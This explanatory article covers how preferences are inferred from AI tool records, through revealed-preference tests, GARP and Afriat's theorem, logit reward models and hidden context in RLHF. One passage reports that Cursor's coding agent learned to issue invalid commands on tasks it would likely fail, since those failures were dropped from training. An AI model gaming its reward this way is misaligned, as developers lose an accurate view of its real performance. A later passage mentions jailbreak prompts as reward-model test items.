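# Inferring people's preferences and values from how they use AI systems

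## Preferences, values and the records AI tools keep

Preference inference from AI use means estimating what a person wants by examining the records an AI tool keeps as they use it. A writing assistant logs which of its drafts the user sends and which she deletes. A chatbot logs the questions, the answers, and the irritated message that follows a bad answer. Companies and researchers use these records to improve a single model for everybody or to personalize a tool for one user. ChatGPT, for example, trains further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For personalization, *Promptile* (2026) describes a research system that saves reusable fragments of a user's old prompts and offers them again, prioritizing them by what the user did with them before.

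Both uses depend on inferring what someone wanted from what they did. Economists have argued about that inference since at least 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists never went that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they kept inferring preferences from behaviour, and AI developers adopted the practice.

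### Preference and value

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in given circumstances, such as tea over coffee at breakfast. It is subjective because the ranking belongs to someone, and comparative because it places one item relative to another. Someone can prefer one draft to another and still think both are terrible, because calling a draft "good" means judging it on its own.

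The options being compared also need to be spelled out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I prefer dogs to cats" may mean preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If the speaker already has a cat, it may mean preferring both animals to only the cat. Similarly, "I prefer short emails" could mean preferring the same content in fewer words, or preferring less content.

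A value is something a person holds important across many situations and would cite as a reason for a choice. Honesty is a value for someone who points out that a waiter undercharged her and also tells a friend an unwelcome truth. A liking for tea applies to fewer situations. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to emotion and serve as standards. He distinguishes them from norms and attitudes, which usually concern a specific action, object or situation. The European Social Survey (2023) uses the same conception in its questionnaire on human values, giving the examples of honesty and obedience, which can each matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics, with family and with strangers.

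Values and preferences are loosely connected. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about values and can serve as proxies for them. But a preference can also come from habit or from using a small phone screen, which makes it harder to infer values from preferences. Sometimes a person has not formed a preference yet. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), preferences in a new context form through reflection, which turns latent values into a concrete ranking.

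AI developers have mostly collected people's preferences, expecting to learn their values from them. A standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model toward the answers that people favour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this use of preferences in place of values to an assumption in economics that an observer can infer an agent's values or goals from its behaviour. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF consequently treats deep moral commitments and superficial likings alike. For example, it does not distinguish a click against an insulting answer from a click against an answer with too many bullet points.

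### Statements, choices and choice models

A stated preference is what a person says she wants in a survey, an instruction or a conversation, such as "keep my emails under a hundred words". A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what she chooses among available options. If she has a short draft and a long one on the screen and sends the short one, the observer infers that she prefers it. Under the simplest formal rule, X ranks at least as high as Y if the person chose X from a set that also contained Y. A log that holds the accepted draft but not the alternatives therefore doesn't support any ranking. Separate tests check whether a long series of choices fits a single ranking.

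Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes two more limits of revealed preferences as a guide for AI. They give reliable information only about choices people face in real life, and people sometimes prefer things that harm them.

A utility function gives each option a numerical score, so that a person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the scores matters, so scoring tea 2 and coffee 1 describes the same preference as scoring tea 200 and coffee 5. These scores don't show how much more the person likes tea, which economists usually try to measure through choices between gambles. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean pleasure, but the term does not have that meaning here.

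A choice model is an assumption about how preferences, beliefs and error combine to produce a choice. In the crudest model, people always choose the available option they like most. That may be adequate for a choice between two sweets, but a student's choice of university course depends on what she believes the course will lead to, so a model of it needs her beliefs as well as her preferences. Small choices can depend on beliefs too. A user may send the shorter of two drafts because she wrongly thinks the longer one leaves out the date of the meeting, or because her thumb slipped. A model that ignores belief and error would count either case as a preference for short drafts.

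Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind that causes choices or only a summary of a pattern in them. A summary may be enough for a tool that only has to guess a user's next click, but not for explaining why she chose as she did or working out what she would do if she had different beliefs.

A domain is a kind of decision, such as book purchases, insurance or writing style. For example, the tone of an email and the excess on a car policy belong to different domains.

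### What the tools record

An interaction trace is any record a tool keeps of use. The common ones differ a good deal in what they can support.

- Prompts show what someone asked for in her own words, and an instruction inside a prompt ("make it friendlier") is a stated preference. The wish may be somebody else's, such as a boss whose letter she is writing, and a prompt leaves out whatever she took for granted.
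- A choice between two answers ranks those two. Google occasionally shows users of AI Studio, its site for trying out its models, two responses side by side and asks which they prefer. The click doesn't show that the winner was any good. In *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user describes a pair of answers that differed in little more than a capital letter, and other pairs in which both answers were wrong.
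- Ratings, usually a thumb up or down, record a verdict on one answer. The verdict may concern the facts, the tone or the length. OpenAI collects the entire conversation along with the thumb, which gives some context for guessing.
- Edits say more than ratings do, because the user supplies the alternative herself. One way to use them, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) explains, is to rank the edited version above the original. But an edit may only correct a fact that the tool had no way of knowing, and an untouched paragraph may be one that she never read.
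- Acceptance shows that a suggestion beat the alternatives at that moment, including the alternative of typing it oneself. People also accept text and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, on the coding assistant Copilot, therefore distinguishes the characters that programmers accept and retain from bare acceptance.
- Regeneration, a request for a fresh answer to the same prompt, often means disappointment. It may also come from a user who liked the first answer and wants another to compare it with.
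- Abandonment, when the user stops midway, fits failure, success (she had what she needed) and a ringing phone.

In a chat, the user's next message is also a trace of their preferences. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort such messages into praise, a rephrased request, a complaint that the answer was wrong, a complaint that includes the correction, and a request for missing information. Even an explicit correction can reflect the user's preference rather than a mistake in the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The correction is useful evidence about this user, but using it to train a model for everyone would teach the model that pasta is vegan by default.

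Tools can also record subtler signals. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) considers mouse movement, which companies could already collect at scale, and eye tracking, which is not yet widely accessible. Both vary strongly with response length, so a user may look at a response for longer only because there is more to read.

### From trace to prediction

The inference has six steps. The tool shows some options, the person chooses, the tool records a trace, the developer applies a choice model to the trace, the model estimates a preference, and the estimate predicts a new choice.

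Cursor, a code editor, runs a version of this on a very large scale. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. When the model has enough confidence it displays a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post that Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov co-wrote, explains how the record of acceptances changes later suggestions. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to each accepted suggestion, −0.25 to each rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

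0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. Training then pushes the model toward suggestions with higher reward, and toward silence where acceptance is unlikely. (The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.) Putting a new version in front of users and collecting the data for the next round takes one and a half to two hours.

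No one in this loop writes down what programmers want. Jain and his co-authors presume that training will lead the model to represent the chance of acceptance internally. A single number, the reward, serves as both the choice model and the estimated preference. This works well enough for suggesting code, but it predicts key presses without explaining the reasons for them.

An error can enter at any of the six steps. Exposure, meaning which options the system showed and how prominently, limits what the person could choose. Errors in the recording step can be less obvious. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards for further training. To compare versions of the agent, the company measured how often an edit stayed in the code and how often the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. At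 first the developers discarded every training example in which the agent had issued an invalid command. The agent then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

At the last step, prediction, somebody has to decide which new choices resemble the old ones. If a user of *Promptile* often rejects a fragment in some situation, the system lowers that fragment's priority in comparable cases, so its predictions depend heavily on which cases count as comparable. The same is true of any profile, the set of statements or numbers that a system stores about one user, and of the memories that some chatbots carry from one conversation into the next. A record that a user "dislikes formality" goes much further beyond the evidence than a record that the user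 "rejected this greeting in a letter to the bank".

### Three standards of success

An inference about a person's preferences or values can correctly predict their next similar choice or their choices in another domain, or it can match what they endorse on reflection.

Predicting the next similar choice is the easiest of these to check. The developer hides some recorded choices, predicts them from the rest, and counts how many predictions are correct. Checking predictions about another domain requires records from that domain, which a company with a single product may not have.

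Endorsement on reflection is hard even to define. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats it as the degree to which a person, looking back with the preferences she has at some final time, still supports the way things went. The answer then depends on when she looks back, and by then the tool may have changed what she wants. An older philosophical proposal avoids this by appealing to ideally considered preferences, which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, with no mistakes in reasoning. Nobody has an easy way to find out what those are. A developer can give people time and information before asking them, but this only approximates such reflection.

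Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting another. A tool might correctly conclude that its user, on reflection, endorses going to the gym, and still wrongly predict every Tuesday evening that the user will go.

### The user who accepts short drafts

Marta, an invented user, manages rented flats and answers her tenants' emails on her phone between viewings. For each message, her assistant offers a short reply and a long one. Over 50 messages, she sends the short reply 46 times. The assistant's choice model assumes that Marta picks the draft that scores higher for her, apart from the odd slip. It therefore gives short drafts the higher score and predicts that she will keep choosing them. It is right for 45 of the next 50 messages, so it predicts similar choices very well. The assistant adds "prefers brevity" to her profile.

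Then Marta asks the same assistant to help her choose buildings insurance. Because of that line, it cuts the comparison to three sentences per policy, but she asks for the full wording and spends an evening reading the exclusions. It suggests novellas for her holiday reading, but she buys an eight-hundred-page history of the Ottoman Empire. What she did with email drafts didn't predict either choice.

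On a quiet afternoon in December, Marta rereads the replies she sent. A tenant had written four paragraphs about mould in a child's bedroom, and the reply was "Noted, will send someone." Marta is embarrassed. Treating tenants considerately matters to her, and she would cite it to explain much of how she runs the business. She had sent the short drafts because she could check them at a glance, whereas the long ones tended to promise repairs by dates she hadn't agreed to.

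The assistant was right that Marta preferred the short draft when she was on her phone between viewings and had only those two drafts to choose from. Its mistake was to infer that she liked brevity in general. The usual records would not have exposed this, because she accepted the drafts, kept every word and never complained to the assistant. GitHub met a related problem with Copilot, where a heavy focus on acceptance rates risked favouring a high volume of simple, short suggestions. It responded by also counting the text that users keep, but Marta's drafts would have scored very well on that measure too. The assistant could have gathered better evidence by varying the options, for example by offering her a long draft without the invented promises on a day when she was at her desk.

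## Testing whether a person's choices fit any consistent preference

Marta's assistant treated her choices as if they came from one stable ranking of drafts. Economists can test that assumption before estimating anything. They take a record of what someone chose and what else she could have chosen, and check whether any single ranking of the options could have produced all of those choices.

### From one choice to a chain of choices

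Samuelson's theory concerned a shopper who buys bundles of goods at known prices. If she buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, economists call x "directly revealed preferred" to y. She could have afforded y if p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p. If y was cheaper than x, the preference is strict, because she could have bought y and had money left over for a little more of something.

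Under Samuelson's weak axiom, if one choice reveals x as preferred to a different bundle y, no other choice may reveal y as preferred to x. But a person's choices can satisfy this rule and still form a cycle. Suppose she picks a short draft over a long one, the long one over a bulleted one, and the bulleted one over the short one. These choices satisfy the axiom because no two of them directly contradict each other, but no ranking of the drafts fits all three.

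Detecting such circles requires indirect revealed preference, where a chain of direct preferences connects x to z through other bundles. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 forbids every circle among different bundles. The generalized axiom (GARP) is slightly more lenient and forbids only circles that contain a strict preference. Hal Varian gave it this form in 1982, reworking a condition that Sydney Afriat had published in 1967. Under GARP, if a chain of choices reveals x as preferred to y, then x must cost at least as much as y at the prices in effect when the person bought y.

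### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

Anyone who always buys the affordable bundle with the highest utility will satisfy GARP, provided she prefers more to less. (Someone indifferent between all bundles could buy anything, so no record of purchases could be inconsistent with her preferences.) Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function under which every purchase was the best one affordable. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theorem and its extensions.

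The proof builds the function. For each purchase t, at prices pₜ, it looks for a number uₜ, the score of the bundle xₜ, and a positive number λₜ, roughly the worth of one more unit of money at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers have to satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most the utility of the extra money s would have cost at t's prices. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find such numbers uₜ and λₜ or establish that there are none. If they exist, the utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases.

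This function is continuous, increasing and concave, which means roughly that extra amounts add less and less utility. Purchases at fixed prices can't refute concavity, because any such record that fits some preference for more over less also fits a concave utility function. The theorem shows only that a fitting function exists, and usually many functions fit the same purchases equally well.

### Ten credits a month

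Suppose an AI tool gives a user 10 credits a month to spend on reports and images, and changes the prices after the first month.

| Month | Price of a report | Price of an image | Reports and images bought | Cost | Cost of the other month's bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |

In the first month, the user spent 10 credits on 4 reports and 2 images when 2 reports and 4 images would have cost 8. In the second month, the user spent 10 credits on 2 reports and 4 images when 4 reports and 2 images would have cost 8. The first purchase implies a strict preference for the report-heavy bundle and the second implies the opposite, so the record violates the weak axiom and GARP. Afriat's inequalities also fail. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible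 when both λs are positive.

A record either satisfies GARP or violates it, so Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how far a record falls short. It relaxes the test with a number e between 0 and 1. A bundle counts as passed over only if it cost at most e times what the person spent, so e = 1 gives the ordinary test. In the example, each bundle cost 8 when the user spent 10 on the other, so each purchase reveals a preference only if 8 ≤ 10e, or e ≥ 0.8. Above 0.8, both preferences are strict and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, both are weak, so they are consistent if the user values the bundles equally. The index is the highest e that leaves no violation, which here is 0.8.

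An index of 0.8 means that one utility function can explain both purchases if we assume the user may have wasted up to a fifth of the budget each month. It doesn't mean that 80% of the choices were consistent. Dropping either preference ends the contradiction, so the index depends on the one that takes the smaller budget reduction to drop. If one of the two passed-over bundles had cost 9.5 credits, the index would have been 0.95.

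The user's choices may have changed because their circumstances did. For example, they may have had a board meeting in the first month and a poster campaign in the second. The test assumes one ranking for the whole period, so a change of circumstances can look the same as confusion.

### How consistent people turn out to be

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large test, run online with 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel designed to be representative of Dutch-speaking households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a red account and a blue one by choosing a position on a line on a graph. The computer then picked one account, with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid out one randomly chosen round, at a euro for every four points. The line's slope and position varied randomly between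 rounds, so giving up a blue point added many red points in some rounds and few in others.

The average index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Only 269 people (22.8%) had no contradictions, and 534 (45.2%) scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested for near-consistency. Choi and colleagues also found the largest set of each person's choices that fit together, which averaged about 22 of the 25. The average index was 0.920 among participants under 35 and 0.843 among those 65 and over.

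People who scored one standard deviation higher on the index also tended to have 15 to 19% more household wealth, after adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of a decision-making ability that applies across domains. The main estimate is a correlation from 517 households, though it changed little when they added measures of risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan. Even on their reading, the consistency of a person's choices carries over from the laboratory to household finance, not the content of her preferences.

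In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at Berkeley completed 50 rounds each and had a higher average, 0.954. Their test was also harder, because more rounds leave more room for contradiction. Dziewulski and colleagues say violations are very common in studies of purchases, and they cite experiments as recent as 2023 that report them.

### Why passing proves little

A single purchase always satisfies GARP. Any number of purchases also satisfies it if prices stay the same, only the budget grows, and the person spends all of it each time, because the budget lines never cross. When the person bought the cheaper bundle, they couldn't afford the more expensive one they bought later, so the earlier purchase can't contradict the later one.

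Crossing budgets help reveal inconsistent choices, but two of them don't help much. Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 to measure the power of such a test, meaning its chance of detecting someone who has no preferences, by simulating a person who picks a random point on each budget line. In the credits example, a random purchase in the first month would also have been affordable in the second month one time in three, and vice versa. A contradiction requires both, so it occurs one time in nine, and a user who chose at random would pass the test the other eight times.

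The Dutch experiment was far more demanding. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers on 25 budgets each, and every one of them violated GARP. Their average index was 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. An index of 0.881 is informative because random choice would rarely have produced it. Without a comparison to random choice, a high index may only mean that the test was easy.

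Even in a powerful test, consistent choices can be bad ones. A participant who puts every point into the red account in every round gets a perfect index of 1, because she behaves exactly like someone who cares only about red points. But when the line offers either 50 red points or 100 blue ones, she takes the 50, although both accounts are equally likely to pay, a choice hardly anyone would defend on reflection. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's record, with the accounts and their prices swapped, because two equally likely accounts should be interchangeable. This lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

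They also point out that people may handle a hard problem by adopting a simple rule. Their choices can then be consistent but reveal the rule instead of their preference. If Marta had sent the short draft all 50 times because she could check it at a glance, she would have passed any consistency test and still been embarrassed in December.

### When the menu changes the meaning of a choice

All of these tests treat an option as the same thing wherever it appears. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to this in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), arguing that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

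In his best-known example, a dinner guest can take the last apple or nothing, and she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She seems to prefer taking nothing to taking an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, which violates the weak axiom. But in both cases she is following the same rule, that one shouldn't take the last piece of fruit.

A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, someone would rather have tea with a distant acquaintance than stay at home, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the two examples. The guest's rule about apples has to mention what else is in the basket, whereas a wish to avoid drug users can be stated without mentioning any menu. The offer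 of cocaine only shows that this acquaintance may be a drug user.

Something similar could easily happen with an AI tool. Suppose Marta prefers a detailed draft to a short one. Then the assistant adds a third draft, which promises a plumber on a day nobody has agreed to. She realizes the assistant invents things, stops trusting the detailed draft too, and sends the short one. The log shows that her choice between the first two drafts reversed, even though she behaved sensibly.

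The usual way to resolve the contradiction is to describe the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" count as different options. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, offer a formal alternative for norms. They list every combination of menu and option that the norm prohibits, and require only that the person choose the best of the remaining options. The guest's choices meet this requirement because good manners prohibit taking the last apple.

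Redescription needs a limit, because if an option's description may always include the menu it came from, no option ever appears on two menus and nobody can fail the test. The formal version has the same weakness, since a norm against everything except what the person chose would excuse any record of choices. Bossert and Suzumura don't recommend using arbitrary norms, but telling a real norm from an excuse requires knowing why the person chose as she did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who develop a general method of redescription, accept that it leaves Sen's argument intact. That seems right, because a consistency test can begin only after someone has decided which differences between options matter to the person, and this can't be determined from a list of her choices.

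### Which AI-tool records are suitable

The price-based version of the test requires a tool that charges separately for different features and changes their relative prices. Users must also know the prices and have no reason to save their credits. A flat subscription with unlimited use doesn't provide this data.

GARP can be tested on choices from menus without prices, but only if the record includes everything on offer and the menus overlap. Most interaction traces fail one of these conditions. Thumb ratings and rejected code suggestions have no recorded alternative. Side-by-side comparisons like those in Google's AI Studio record the whole menu, but the two responses answer one particular prompt and may never appear again. If no response appears in more than one comparison, the choices cannot contradict each other, however many are recorded.

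Analysts can group options, for example into "short" and "long", so that the same options appear in more than one choice, but the result then depends on the grouping. Marta sent the short draft 46 times out of 50. If all short drafts count as one option and all long drafts as another, at most 46 of her choices are consistent with each other. The other four are either slips, which models of random error can accommodate, or signs that something else mattered to her. If each draft counts as a separate option, all 50 choices would be consistent whatever she sent, so the test can't detect inconsistency.

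A developer could get better data by controlling which replies a user chooses between. The assistant might write replies in a few fixed styles and show the user every possible pair. With three styles there are only three pairs, and random choices would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) just a quarter of the time. With five styles there are ten pairs, and random choices would contain a cycle about 88% of the time, so a record without one would be reasonable evidence that the user ranks the styles. The replies would have to differ only in style, which is hard to arrange because longer replies tend to add content, such as a promise to send a plumber.

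## Estimating preferences from noisy choices

A consistency test shows only that four of Marta's 50 choices don't fit a ranking that puts short drafts first. A statistical choice model allows for error and uses the 46-to-4 split to estimate how strongly she preferred short drafts and how uncertain that estimate is.

### The logit model

The most common such model is the logit model. For two options A and B,

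P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u_A − u_B))).

P(A over B) is the probability that the person chooses A when offered both, u_A and u_B are the utilities of the options, and exp is the exponential function. The noise parameter b is a positive number that sets how closely choices follow utilities. When b is near 0, the person chooses almost at random, and when b is very large, they nearly always pick the option with the higher utility. With b = 1, a utility difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Errors are therefore most common when the person values the options about equally.

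Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model for pairs in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived a version for larger sets of options by assuming that the odds of choosing A rather than B stay the same whatever other options are available. Marta would violate this assumption if seeing a third draft with an invented plumber made her stop trusting the detailed one. Developers who train chatbots with RLHF usually use the Bradley-Terry version to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score corresponding to u.

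Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. The procedure returns an answer even when no set of utilities matches the person's behaviour. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the result is then the closest logit approximation, with more weight on pairs the person saw more often. Suppose a user chooses short drafts over long ones, long over bulleted, and bulleted over short, each 90% of the time. If all three pairs came up equally often, the model would give the three styles the same utility and predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair.

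### Why the scale is arbitrary

In the formula, b and the utilities appear only as the product b(u_A − u_B), so a difference of 2 with b = 1 gives the same 88% chance of choosing A as a difference of 1 with b = 2. Observing more choices can't distinguish these cases, so analysts usually set b to 1 and measure utility relative to the person's own noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a similar result for bell-curve noise and shows that comparing each response with two fixed thresholds, as well as with other responses, would determine the scale.

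Noisy choices make it hard to compare people's preferences. If one user picks the short answer 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the first may care more about brevity, or both may care equally and the second may be paying less attention.

Adding the same number to every utility also doesn't change the predicted choices, so choices reveal only the differences between utilities. Estimating those differences requires a chain of comparisons linking the options, a condition that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states formally. If a user compares emails only with emails and novels only with novels, the two sets of scores can't be compared with each other, and a novel that scores 3 isn't necessarily better for her than an email that scores 2.

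### Ten choices about length

Suppose a user chooses a short answer over a long one in 7 of 10 comparisons. With b = 1, the best estimate of the utility difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Its standard error is √(1/7 + 1/3), or about 0.69, so a rough 95% interval is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.69, or −0.5 to 2.2.

| Short answers chosen | Estimated difference | Rough 95% interval | Chance of choosing short implied by the interval |
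| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | −0.5 to 2.2 | 38% to 90% |
| 21 of 30 | 0.85 | 0.1 to 1.6 | 52% to 84% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 60% to 78% |
| 46 of 50 (Marta) | 2.4 | 1.4 to 3.5 | 81% to 97% |

After ten choices, the user might strongly prefer short answers, have no preference, or slightly prefer long ones. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the same length at least seven times in about a third of such sets of ten choices. A tool with only this history could reasonably put the short answer first, but it has no good reason to stop offering the long one or to write "prefers brevity" in the user's profile. Halving the width of the interval around the estimated preference takes about four times as many choices.

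The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent and that the user's circumstances stay the same. If she made all ten choices on one hurried afternoon, they are weaker evidence about what she will choose next week than the interval suggests.

Very short records can also make the estimated difference infinite. If the user picks the short answer all ten times, a larger difference always fits the record better. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) avoids this by replacing the logarithm with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to one over the number of wins, minus the same sum for the losses. Ten out of ten then gives 2.93, and seven out of ten gives 0.76. Short histories are common. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users,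 an average of fewer than three votes each.

### From two lengths to a personal reward model

Real answers differ in more than length. A personal reward model describes each answer by several features and gives the user a weight for each one. For example,

u = w₁ × length + w₂ × friendliness + w₃ × detail.

Suppose a user's weights are −1.2 per hundred words, +0.8 for a friendly tone and +0.5 for each useful detail. A friendly draft is a hundred words longer than a curt one and has two more useful details. Its utility is higher by −1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 0.6, so under the model it has a 65% chance of being chosen, even though the user dislikes length. The same weights apply to any pair of answers, so every choice helps to estimate them and the tool doesn't have to repeat a comparison. But if longer drafts always contain more detail, the effects of length and detail can't be separated using the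 choices alone.

Features can be learned instead of chosen by hand. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) have a language model learn them from many raters' choices, with each choice labelled by rater. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression. They tested this on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten choices per user, the model predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When the features were learned without rater labels, a model with personal weights predicted choices about as well as one without them. The simulated users followed the assumed kind of rule exactly, so the test shows that the method can find such preferences if they exist, but it doesn't show that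 real people have them.

The preferences a method can represent also depend on the weights it allows. *LoRe* (2025), a similar method, combines several basic reward functions using a set of weights for each user. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that LoRe's weights can't be negative. If its only basic function rewarded brevity, LoRe would have to treat everyone as liking brevity. It would need a second function that rewards length to represent anyone who doesn't.

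### Borrowing from other users

A developer could fit one set of weights to all users or a separate set to each. A single set, called a pooled model, draws on plenty of data but doesn't show how any individual differs from the rest. Separate sets can capture those differences, but there is little data for estimating each one. Economists long favoured pooled models. Greene, in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, quotes Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi, who wrote in 1999 that economists often treated differences between people as a statistical nuisance.

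Partial pooling is a compromise that starts from the average user and moves toward the individual as evidence accumulates. Suppose the average user slightly prefers long answers, with a difference of −0.4 in favour of short ones, and individual users vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The share of the gap between the average and the user's own estimate that the model should cross is

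(variance between users) / (variance between users + squared standard error).

For the user who chose 7 of 10, this share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.48), or about 0.34. Her combined estimate is −0.4 + 0.34 × (0.85 + 0.4), or about 0.03, so the model predicts that she is about equally likely to choose either option. If she had chosen 70 of 100, the share would be 0.84 and the estimate 0.65.

This improves the estimate for most users, because most people in such a population who choose the short answer seven times out of ten are closer to the average than their record suggests. The estimate is less accurate for unusual users. Someone who needs short answers because she listens to them through a screen reader may have a true difference of 0.85, yet after ten choices the model still treats her as indifferent. Unusual preferences take longer to detect when other users are more alike. If users varied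 only half as much around the average, the estimate would be just 0.31 even after a hundred choices.

Eldagla and colleagues build partial pooling into a reward model by writing each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal part. During fitting, they penalize large personal parts. A heavy penalty produces a pooled model, while without a penalty each user's choices determine the personal part. On two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers, the personal parts did not reliably improve prediction, and with only five choices from a new user they made it slightly worse. Eldagla and colleagues caution that their method may miss weaker preferences or ones it represents badly.

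### When raters differ in ways the model can't see

A pooled model gives every answer a single score even when its users disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what that score means. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions the rater received.

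"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to appear, the fitted scores rank the options by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another option in the set. It therefore reflects how often people choose an option, but largely leaves out how much the option matters to them. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users a little but greatly harms the students who need the money.

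*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example of a similar case. For 90% of users, response 1 has a utility of 0.5 and response 2 a utility of 1. The other 10% find response 2 offensive, and for them the utilities are 0.5 and −10. With b = 1, the majority chooses response 2 about 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so users choose it about 56% of the time overall. A single model therefore ranks response 2 higher, even though its average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for response 1.

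The ranking can also depend on options that nobody likes best. In another example from the same paper, half the users give response 1 a utility of 6 and response 2 a utility of 1, while the other half give them 3 and 9. A single model ranks response 2 slightly above response 1. Adding a third response, with a utility of 2 for everyone, reverses that order, because users choose response 1 over the third response more often than they choose response 2 over it.

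Average utility may not be the right target. Calculating it requires putting one person's −10 on the same scale as another person's 1, and choices can't establish a shared scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their argument against the pooled model is only that developers shouldn't read its scores as average utilities. The model ranks options by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but no method that uses only comparisons without that context can recover this ranking in every case.

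Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked for hidden context in a real dataset. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the reward model wasn't given the instruction used for each comparison. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both. They also trained a model that estimates a range of utilities for each response. Training on both halves together produced wider ranges, a sign of hidden disagreement. Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced the share of prompts for which the harmful response scored higher from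 25% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

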